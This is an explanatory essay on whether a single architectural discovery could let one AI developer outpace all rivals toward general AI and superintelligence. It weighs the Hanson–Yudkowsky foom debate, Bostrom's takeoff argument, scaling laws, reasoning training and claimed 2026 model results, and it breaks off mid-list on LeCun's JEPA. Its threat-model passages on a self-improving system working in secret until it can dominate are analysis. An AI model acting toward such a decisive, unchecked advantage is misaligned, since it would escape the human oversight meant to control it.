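# Could one architectural insight let a single developer overtake all others in building general AI?

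## The scenario and the conditions it depends on

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, including learning new work unaided. Some researchers expect it to come from present methods once developers apply enough computing power and data. Others expect it to come from a long run of small improvements that spread quickly from one developer to the next. A third group thinks present methods lack some basic idea about how to build a learning system, and that whoever finds it first could pass every rival within months. That developer might then build superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. If the third group is right, control of the technology could depend on a single discovery.

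### Architecture, training, compute and scaling

An architecture is the design of a learning system, meaning its parts and how information flows between them. It is like the layout of a restaurant kitchen, which fixes where the stations stand and who hands plates to whom, but not what the cooks know how to make. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that first learn to predict text and then learn to follow instructions, reason and act. Nearly all LLMs share one architecture, the transformer, which can draw directly on the preceding words as it processes each word.

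A new network can do nothing useful because its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. A training run sets them. The computer takes a stretch of text, has the network guess the next word, measures how far off the guess was, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved it. It repeats this over trillions of words. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the whole process in simplified form as building a large computer, using it to train a predictor on a very large body of data, then applying other techniques to bring out abilities that the predictor already has. The architecture, the rule for adjusting the numbers and the recipe for the run together make up the method.

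Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training or running a system. Like labour-hours on a building job, it measures the amount of work done, regardless of the quality of the design. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), a run of 10^27 FLOP would take a standard laptop 30 million years. Leaked data cited in the same article suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days.

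Scaling means using more compute and data with known methods. For several generations, each new GPT model was scaled up roughly a hundredfold from the last, and abilities appeared that nobody had designed in. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in written steps. The scenario supposes that at some point further progress will require a new architectural insight, and that only one developer will have it.

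### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

The best-known version of the scenario comes from a 2008 blog debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, over whether a single AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. They debated it again live in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both rounds; "foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself.

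Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so fast that it plans to work in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought the project faltered because tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few key ones. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor comparison because Engelbart's tools helped only slightly in making better tools. He preferred to compare AI with the rise of human intelligence.

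By 2011 Yudkowsky was describing the scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds some deep insights to what others have published and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. Hanson attributed the disagreement to whether people lean towards "architecture or content". If the power of a mind lies mostly in its structure, a system with the right structure and an internet connection can acquire the rest itself. But a newcomer with a better structure would still start too far behind to catch up if that power lies in content, meaning all the facts, routines and strategies that a mind or a society has accumulated. Hanson compared this to building a better-planned New York in the desert. Few people would move there, because New York's strength comes from the many people already in it doing many specific things.

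Yudkowsky's evidence was mainly biological. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about five million years ago, which is too recent for evolution to have built much new machinery, and the two species have almost the same brain areas. Yet chimpanzees do no science, and humans have overtaken species that had been accumulating adaptations for far longer. He concluded that a modest change in design can enormously increase how fast a mind acquires content. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) answered that culture explains the same facts without a great architectural advantage. Language let humans pass on and accumulate what they learned, and culture brings very little benefit until there is enough to support it.

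We can't decide between these explanations from the history of one species, and Yudkowsky admitted that both men were reasoning from a single sample. But Hanson's explanation also involves a threshold, since on either account a fairly small change let one lineage far outpace the rest. Hanson's better point is that latecomers to farming and industry could imitate the pioneers and still made large gains, whereas chimpanzees could not imitate humans. Whether rival AI developers resemble latecomers to industry or chimpanzees therefore depends on how easily they can copy the pioneer's idea.

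Yudkowsky was less definite about how many insights remained. He guessed that the field needed about ten more as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality before anyone could build a mind, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. Later in the same debate, when Hanson objected that the basement team would need a whole series of powerful architectural discoveries, he said it seemed more like "one or two". Both figures can be right if the field at large finds and publishes most of the ten and one team happens to find the last. But then other teams may also be only one insight short.

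Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. When an audience member asked whether a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could take over the world, Hanson had no doubt that it could. He doubted only that one team would reach that level of technology alone. He thought one might do so through whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a computer model of it. An emulation does not work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person does. If computing were cheap when the first emulation succeeded, the winner could make a great many fast copies at once. Hanson thought computing was relatively unlikely to be that cheap, but he accepted that one team could gain such a lead by crossing a sharp threshold when a stock of hardware (later called a compute overhang) was already available. He and Yudkowsky disagreed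 about whether ordinary AI software has such a threshold.

The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, a shift Hanson attributed to the usual advantage of contrarians. Later events have not clearly settled the question either. LLMs learned their content from text through one general architecture, without anyone entering facts and routines by hand, which seems to support Yudkowsky. But they needed tens of thousands of chips, and nobody has built anything comparable in a basement. This seems to fit Hanson's claim that the capacities of future AI would come mainly from content and computational resources.

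### From the basement to the laboratory

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a narrower version of the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered how hard it would be to improve AI algorithms during takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he thought it might be very easy if one last key insight arrived when much else was ready. Even a small insight could be enough, just as adding spark plugs is enough to make an otherwise complete car run.

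The discussion attached to the guide raises an objection that is still strong. Discoveries that complete a project seem rare on a large scale, and nothing about intelligence in particular makes them likely, since one could tell the same story about any unfinished project. Bostrom's reasons for expecting quick progress afterwards are also open to doubt. He supposed that a new human-level system might improve fast by reading the whole internet or moving to more hardware, but its developers would probably have done both already on the way to human level.

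Present LLMs have already been trained on an enormous share of what people have written, and they run on some of the largest computers in existence. This removes two of Bostrom's sources of sudden growth. It also helps his argument in a way the objection doesn't account for, because if present models do lack something, the knowledge and hardware would already be in place when someone found the missing idea. In 2025 Bostrom remarked that one lab's key insight might be "a big unlock", and a lab would have both the knowledge and the hardware available.

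### Five conditions

Put as an argument, the scenario needs five things to be true together.

1. Present methods lack something that scaling will not supply.
2. The missing piece comes as one idea or a few.
3. The finder has the compute to use it.
4. The finder keeps it to itself for long enough.
5. Within that lead, the ability of the new system grows fast enough to outclass everyone else's.

Conditions 2 to 5 were discussed in general form in 2008. Hanson listed factors that make the best competitor in a field much better than the others, as Hanson and Yudkowsky record. The list includes "lumpy" designs (those whose quality depends on a few crucial choices), differences in resources, and how much competitors learn about each other's work. Yudkowsky added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Condition 1 is newer because in 2008 no method looked as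 if it might reach general AI just by being scaled up, so nobody needed to state that something was missing.

Hanson argues in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the speed of silicon and software's ability to modify itself do not count towards any one team's lead, because every competing team has them too. Machines could therefore think much faster than people without one developer's machines thinking much faster than another's.

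All five conditions must hold, so even modest doubts about each make the scenario much less likely. If each condition has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the scenario has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the probability is about 3 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Conditions 4 and 5 are also closely linked, because the secret has to last only as long as the growth takes. A three-month lead is ample if the new system outclasses everyone in three weeks, but of little use if it needs two years.

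A weaker version of the scenario doesn't require condition 1. In this version, present methods would eventually reach general AI, and the new idea only makes them much more efficient. Researchers express such an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Transformer quotes an estimate by Josh You, of the research organisation Epoch AI, that a run with a hundred times GPT-4's pretraining compute would occupy 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months. A developer whose idea was worth a hundredfold gain could get the same result from the 25,000 older chips used to train GPT-4. Its rivals could in principle match that result with existing methods, but they would need a hundred times as much compute.

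This version has some recent support, though it is mixed. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), Pachocki expects that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could begin "as soon as 2027", since simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. The scenario needs overlooked simple ideas, but a large number of them would support it less, because many developers would have a chance to find some.

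Progress within one company can be uneven, as it has been at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a huge leap to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the company's next internal model. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it is. OpenAI attributes the leap mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. Even if the leap is entirely real, OpenAI still shares the lead with other developers.

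### A small team or a large laboratory

Who finds the insight matters a good deal. In the small-team case, as in Yudkowsky's basement scenario, the finder is an outsider and the new method needs little compute. Condition 3 is easy to meet if the method really needs so little, but the team depends heavily on secrecy, because any large company that learned the idea could run it at once on vastly more hardware.

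In the large-lab case, a leading developer with a large stock of compute finds the idea. The idea can require a lot of compute, and it need not be sufficient by itself, because the developer can combine it with the data, trained models and engineers it already has. But the developer has to pull ahead of rivals of similar size and resources that start close behind and are working on similar problems.

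In December 2026 the developers in that position are above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which offer the strongest public models. The best Chinese models with openly available weights are some months behind. Public models are an imperfect guide to who is ahead, because the leading labs have stronger unreleased ones. Axios reported in November that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than their public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026). An unreleased research version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A developer that had found the missing idea could therefore use it for some time before anyone outside had a model to compare.

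## The case that scaling present methods is enough

The first of the five conditions fails if developers can reach general AI by applying more compute and data to methods they already have. A new insight could still save them money, but they wouldn't need it. The case rests on a regularity researchers measured in 2020 and on what models have done since, above all in 2026.

### How prediction improves with compute

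While a network learns to predict text, its developers track its loss, which measures how poorly it predicts. For each word, they take the probability p that the network gave to the word that actually came next and compute −ln p. The loss is the average of these values over many words. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

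Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss follows a power law: each time compute grows by the same factor, the loss falls by the same proportion. The depth and width of the network made little difference within a wide range. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor, because even a perfect predictor could not always know the next word. If a developer divides compute sensibly between a larger network and more text, their result comes to

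L(C) = E + k × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the compute, E the floor and k a constant. The exponent b sets how quickly the avoidable part of the loss shrinks. Their fit puts E at 1.69 and implies a b of about 0.15.

For Chinchilla, a model trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, or 0.25 above the floor. A hundred times more compute would halve that gap, since 100^(−0.15) is about one half, and bring the loss to about 1.81. Another hundredfold increase would bring it to 1.75. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is in effect choosing between. It would fall from 7.0 to 6.1 and then to 5.8.

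Ten thousand times the compute lowers the loss only slightly, but a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. A network learns spelling and grammar early because they are easy to predict, so later improvement has to come from harder cases, such as the last step of a calculation or the outcome of an experiment. The formula predicts only the loss, though, so nobody can use it to work out how low the loss must go for general AI.

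The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, objects that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, and that Moore's law stopped holding. He is right that nothing guarantees the scaling trend will continue. He also thinks it has already begun to fade. According to the trade magazine R&D World, he cited two disappointing models, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, as evidence in an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society in London. GPT-5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI improved it mainly by using compute in other ways.

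### Practice and longer reasoning

Text prediction teaches a model from what people have written, while in reinforcement learning (RL) a model learns from its own attempts. The developer sets a task whose answer a program can check, has the model try many times, and adjusts the network to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Nobody has to write out the solution. Developers began with mathematics problems, which are easy to grade, and then moved on to code.

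Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe in *RL Environments and RL for Science* how one project turned public code into such tasks. It collected past repairs to programs and their tests, and kept a repair only if at least one test failed before it and passed after it. A model gets the broken version and succeeds if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. The project obtained 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes. Raschka explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that training a model to operate a computer works in much the same way. The model receives a screenshot and outputs a click or a key press, a program carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task succeeds or fails.

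A model can also use more compute after training, by reasoning for longer before it answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why this helps. A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in the largest models, and a problem that needs more steps than that can't be solved in one pass. But the model can write down an intermediate result and continue from it in another pass, as often as it needs to. These written steps are called a chain of thought, and RL trains the model to use them well.

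Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from RL and other training after pretraining. This would explain the flat stretch in pretraining that Mowshowitz found between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It also means that GPT-5 did not test whether a larger pretraining run would be worthwhile.

### Whether reasoning training was a new idea

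Supporters of scaling can count all this as more scaling, while sceptics can count it as the sort of new idea they had said was necessary. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says the first results that convinced OpenAI came in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. He attributes progress in machine intelligence to growing computing power and regards new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling". He thinks meaningful progress on algorithms tends to go with access to compute.

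The new reasoning models were built from an existing transformer, so the architecture did not have to change. The techniques weren't new either. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described a central RL algorithm mathematically in the 1980s, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. But combining these techniques so that an LLM learned to reason in long written steps was a change of method, and pretraining on more text had not produced the same result. Anyone who said in 2022 that LLMs lacked something would have been at least partly right.

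The record since 2023 counts against the claim that scaling is enough, if that means methods stay fixed while spending grows. The record fits a looser version well, in which developers who keep scaling find the ideas they need along the way. This looser claim is compatible with the large-lab case, because one laboratory may find the next idea before the others do. Rivals soon copied reasoning training, and the next idea may or may not be as easy to copy. The small-team case is weaker under the looser claim, since an outsider with little compute can't run the experiments that lead to such ideas.

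### What the models achieved

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks. The model plays a small game it has never seen and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all the games, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best models scored under 1 percent at launch.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on an adapted one. The standard setup deletes the model's reasoning after every move so that all companies' models face the same conditions, while the adapted one lets the model keep it. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 and 100 percent respectively, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's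 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

The adapted figure is probably the better guide to what Astra can do, since a person playing the same games would also remember what they had just tried. The standard figure is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the world. Still, a test designed not to reward memorised knowledge went unbeaten for only about six months.

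Models have improved at ordinary work too. GDPval is a set of mostly digital tasks from 44 occupations, and many of the tasks take a person several hours. Kourabi and Patel report that by January 2026 human graders rated GPT-5.2's work on these tasks as good as an expert's or better about 71 percent of the time. By December the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

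The results in mathematics are even harder to explain as imitation. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes the original proof as some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed both the statement and the proof. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ.

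The proofs were new, so LLMs could not have copied them, which counts against Marcus's description of them as "deeply flawed imitators". But VentureBeat notes that human researchers choose the problems and supply the first strategies, so the proofs are better evidence about LLMs' reasoning than about their ability to run a research programme unaided.

### What the developers changed

If these gains came from a secret change of architecture, they would be better evidence for the scenario than for scaling. OpenAI has disclosed more about the size of the training run than about anything else. It trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That is about four times the leaked figure for GPT-4, and the chips are newer. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026)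 reports that the run lasted 90 to 120 days and estimates its cost at $500 million to $1 billion, by multiplying chip-hours by a typical hourly price. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects the next run to use 400,000 chips.

OpenAI also credits changes in training. Its *GPT-6 Astra* mentions years of research and bold decisions in pretraining, RL and alignment, and Axios reports that for the first time other models had a significant role in supervising the training. Outsiders cannot tell from this how much of the gain came from size and how much from better training methods.

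The architecture may have changed as well. Shortly before the launch, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, in which data go through the same layers more than once. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice. It has the depth of a 44-layer network and needs about as much computation, but stores the weights of only 22 layers. OpenAI has not confirmed the report. Raschka thinks it is very likely true, partly because Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Raschka attributes Astra's success mainly to better training recipes and data.

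Looping would be a poor example of a sudden insight, because researchers published the basic idea in 2018. Its later history supports Pachocki's remark about compute, because a team with only enough compute to test the smallest models would have dropped the idea. In a 2025 experiment that Raschka describes, an ordinary transformer beat a more flexible looped design at the smallest size, but the looped design caught up and often won in larger models.

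### Sutton's bitter lesson

Supporters of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first. General methods based on search and learning later overtook those programs because, unlike hand-built knowledge, they keep improving as computers become cheaper.

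New ideas still matter under this lesson, though people sometimes take it to mean that they don't. Search and learning were ideas, and somebody had to invent each method that put large amounts of compute to good use, including the transformer. The lesson is about which ideas last. It gives researchers reason to doubt a design that copies some theory of how people think, but much less reason to doubt a simple, general design that improves faster than the transformer as compute grows.

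Sutton himself doesn't see LLMs as the final method. R&D World reports that he wrote to Marcus to salute him for arguing "again and again, for the limitations of LLMs". The magazine calls this a reversal, but it may not be one. Pretraining draws on human knowledge, so someone who takes the bitter lesson seriously might expect a system that learns from its own experience to overtake it. Marcus instead wants hybrid systems with specialised parts. If Sutton is right about what should replace LLMs, the missing idea would be most useful to whoever has the most compute, which again favours a large laboratory over a small team.

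### Where scaling might fall short

Human text is limited. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase network size and the amount of training text in about equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so using a hundred times more compute requires about ten times more text, and developers have already used an enormous share of what exists. In Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis grants that this worry has some truth, but says that DeepMind keeps getting more out of existing architectures and data, and that models may be able to learn from synthetic data. RL also depends more on tasks than on text. The leap in OpenAI's pretraining with the GPT-6 models suggests that models could still learn more from the available text.

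One difficulty with RL is that somebody has to build the tasks. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that make training environments for AI developers. A working copy of one website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. They ask whether reaching AGI is just a matter of adding more of these environments. OpenAI credits Astra's professional skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments", a phrase quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. A system that needs new training for each job does not yet learn new work on its own, as general AI would.

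The expense alone won't stop anyone, since a thousand copied websites would cost $20 million, a few percent of the estimated cost of Astra's training run. There is also evidence that skills carry over between fields. Astra worked out games it had never seen, and Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but has not prioritized this. The harder problem is work that no program can grade, or whose success takes months to judge. Jerry Tworek, who was among the firmest believers in RL at OpenAI, used to think large-scale RL was the last thing needed for AGI. He has since left and now says that it has not led to AGI, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026).

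Progress has also been very uneven. Hassabis calls this "jagged intelligence", and Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) cites a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad while such models still made elementary mistakes. OpenAI's published figures for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, are similarly uneven.

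| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 99.9% (adapted setup) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| SRE-Bench | reverse-engineering software | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| AutomationBench | multi-step office workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| MedChemBench | medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench | life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

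If intelligence had improved broadly, the results in the last two rows should have risen more. Pachocki's partial explanation is that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. He also argues that AI doesn't need to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks uneven systems are harmless, but it is weaker support for the claim that scaling will reach general AI, which has to do nearly all intellectual work. R&D World reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AI to stay jagged while its lowest level of performance rises, until it can do almost any intellectual task on a computer. The office workflows row shows such a rise, though from a low level.

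### What researchers and laboratory leaders expect

The best-known survey on this question appeared in the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its 475 respondents were mostly academics, and 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey is now dated, because they answered before any of the results in this section. Theеphrase "current approaches" also leaves open how much a method may change and still count. A respondent could have been right that larger pretraining runs would not be enough and still have underestimated the progress that followed.

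The leaders of the large laboratories are more confident, though to varying degrees. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* reports that Altman, of OpenAI, said at Stanford that betting against the scaling of LLMs "feels quite misguided". He added that LLMs still seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgment. The same article says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently made similar remarks. Brockman went further, saying of text models that the debate was over and "it is going to go to AGI" (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). At Astra's launch, he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios.

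That last belief depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but Astra completes fewer than half of the workflows in AutomationBench. Huang also says that AGI has arrived, but R&D World notes that his test was whether an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Neither claim holds yet under the definition used here, which includes learning new work unaided.

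Altman has also made a statement that seems to point the other way. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes him as betting that there is "another new architecture to find", which he expects to be as large an advance as transformers were over LSTMs, the networks that many language systems used before them. Marcus takes this as a concession that scaling has failed. The quoted words don't go that far, since Altman could consistently believe that present methods will reach AGI and that a better architecture would get there sooner or go further. But they matter for the scenario because the head of a company that has staked vast sums on scaling thinks a single discovery of that size remains to be made, and he was advising others to look for it.

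Hassabis, who comes closest to the middle, told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, and that large foundation models will be either a key component of it or the only one. In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he says that scaling still brings results, though somewhat smaller ones than at the start. Even so, he shortened his forecast for AGI from 5–8 years in February to 2–3 years by October, as the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Either he thinks the breakthroughs are close, or he now thinks AGI depends less on them.

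People on both sides of this debate have a financial interest in their position. OpenAI needs to convince investors that larger data centres will be profitable, while researchers who leave to found companies around a new approach need to convince them of the opposite. But the laboratories also have evidence that outsiders lack, because they see their next models first, and they have remained confident in scaling through several generations of models.

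Even if scaling present methods is enough to reach AGI, a new idea could still matter afterwards. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists scaling and changes of technological paradigm as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence. A developer might therefore reach AGI at about the same time as its rivals, by the same methods, and only then find the decisive architecture, perhaps with help from the AI it had just built.

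## What present systems are said to lack

Researchers who doubt that scaling will reach general AI disagree about what is missing. Most name one of four abilities: learning from little data, continuing to learn after training, modelling cause and effect, or learning from experience without human examples. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian article about Genewein's essay, notes that researchers have not agreed whether developers can add these abilities by extending existing architectures or will need new ones. A weakness in present systems supports the scenario of one developer overtaking the others through an architectural insight only if scaling will not fix it and one idea, or a very few, would.

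### Learning from little data

People learn from far less data than LLMs do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total and 200 trillion is a million times, so Patel's "close to a million fold" applies to the largest training runs.

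Patel finds the same inefficiency after pretraining. A developer may pay hundreds of experts for worked examples to teach a model one professional skill. During RL, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task that a student would practise once or twice. He suspects that recent progress has come mainly from more and better data, and doubts that models have become much better at learning from it.

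*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager learning to drive already has almost two decades' experience of seeing and moving, while a new network starts from random numbers. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game. When human players could no longer recognise the ladders, keys and monsters, they needed more than 20 minutes to finish instead of less than two. Most of the same changes made little difference to a learning program, which had no prior knowledge of these objects.

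Evolution may have given people a head start, but Patel argues that it cannot have supplied the knowledge itself, because the human genome is, by his figure, about 3 gigabytes, while the weights (adjustable numbers) of a leading model take up terabytes. Counting sights and sounds raises his estimate of the data a person takes in to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap with models to roughly a thousandfold. But blind and deaf people take in much less and have the same general intelligence, so the extra data probably doesn't explain much. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern adds in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that sensory input is mostly redundant, so its raw volume matters little.

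The brain is also much larger than any LLM, if one very roughly counts each of its 100 trillion or more connections as one weight, and larger networks learn more from each word. Patel uses the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to work out how much this could help. In its full form the law has separate terms for the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

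When a developer divides compute optimally, the first of these terms is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times as large as the second. An infinitely large network would remove the first term. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss, so the developer would need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten. Even an infinite network would therefore close only a small part of the gap.

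The calculation assumes that developers keep training in the usual way. Gwern speculates that training extremely oversized networks on small, carefully filtered datasets, with much larger adjustments at each step, might make them generalise as people do. If this worked, the missing piece would be a training method. Testing it calls for networks with trillions of weights, so a large laboratory would be in the best position to try it.

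Some systems already learn quickly by trying out actions in a learned model before taking them. EfficientZero V2 does this with video games. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, it reached a mean score of 2.43 after two hours of play on each Atari game, on a scale where 1 is the human baseline, but it still did badly on games that require long exploration.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, replies in the comments on the same essay that imagined practice should count as well. As a fairer test, he proposes that a learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos and wandering around virtual worlds, then learn to drive in 30 hours. He says no known algorithm can do this. The essay's author gives a probability of perhaps 60 percent that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person with about two years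 of varied driving experience.

A large gap remains after these corrections, though the million-fold figure should not be taken at face value. It is less clear whether the gap stands in the way of general AI. As Dwarkesh Patel points out, a developer pays for training once and then uses the result in billions of sessions, so even very inefficient learning can be profitable for common tasks. Inefficient learning is a more serious handicap in unfamiliar work, where there may be no data to buy.

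### Continuing to learn after training

An LLM can learn some things quickly. It will often use an unfamiliar notation correctly for the rest of a session after seeing one example. But its weights do not change, because developers normally fix them when training ends. Anything new has to stay in the context window, the text the model can draw on at one time, or in notes it can read later.

Byrnes thinks this is a basic limit. He grants that an LLM might come up with a new mathematical concept, but doubts it could work with the concept for months and build others on it with all of that knowledge in its context window. Humanity developed language, science and a world economy without outside training data. Byrnes does not think millions of LLMs sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years would do anything similar.

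The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the weights. One difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which the adjustments that store new material also disturb the weights that hold older knowledge. Sutton considers this "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units of the network to random values so that the network always has some capacity for new learning. It was designed for a somewhat different problem, networks gradually losing the ability to learn, and a cure for forgetting would still have to work at the size of a leading LLM.

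The other difficulty is deciding what the model should learn from. If an LLM trains on a faithful sample of its own output, nothing changes on average, because it already predicts that output as well as possible. If it trains only on its conclusions, Byrnes expects it to entrench its mistakes, reason from them and make worse ones.

But developers can collect what a million copies of a model did in a week, keep only what passed a test or an experiment, and train the next model on that. Human generations pass on knowledge in much the same way. This seems a good answer to Byrnes in mathematics and programming, where work is quick and easy to check, but it is a poor one for work that is slow or hard to judge.

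### Models of cause and effect

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for helping to develop deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he said in July 2026 that he had left to build world models and that he considers LLMs a dead end. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. A robot with a good one can compare several movements before making any.

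One could train a model to predict every pixel of the next video frame, but much of that detail is irrelevant or impossible to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the missing part of an input, such as a video.

1. The training program hides part of a video clip.
2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers that summarises it.
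3. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part.
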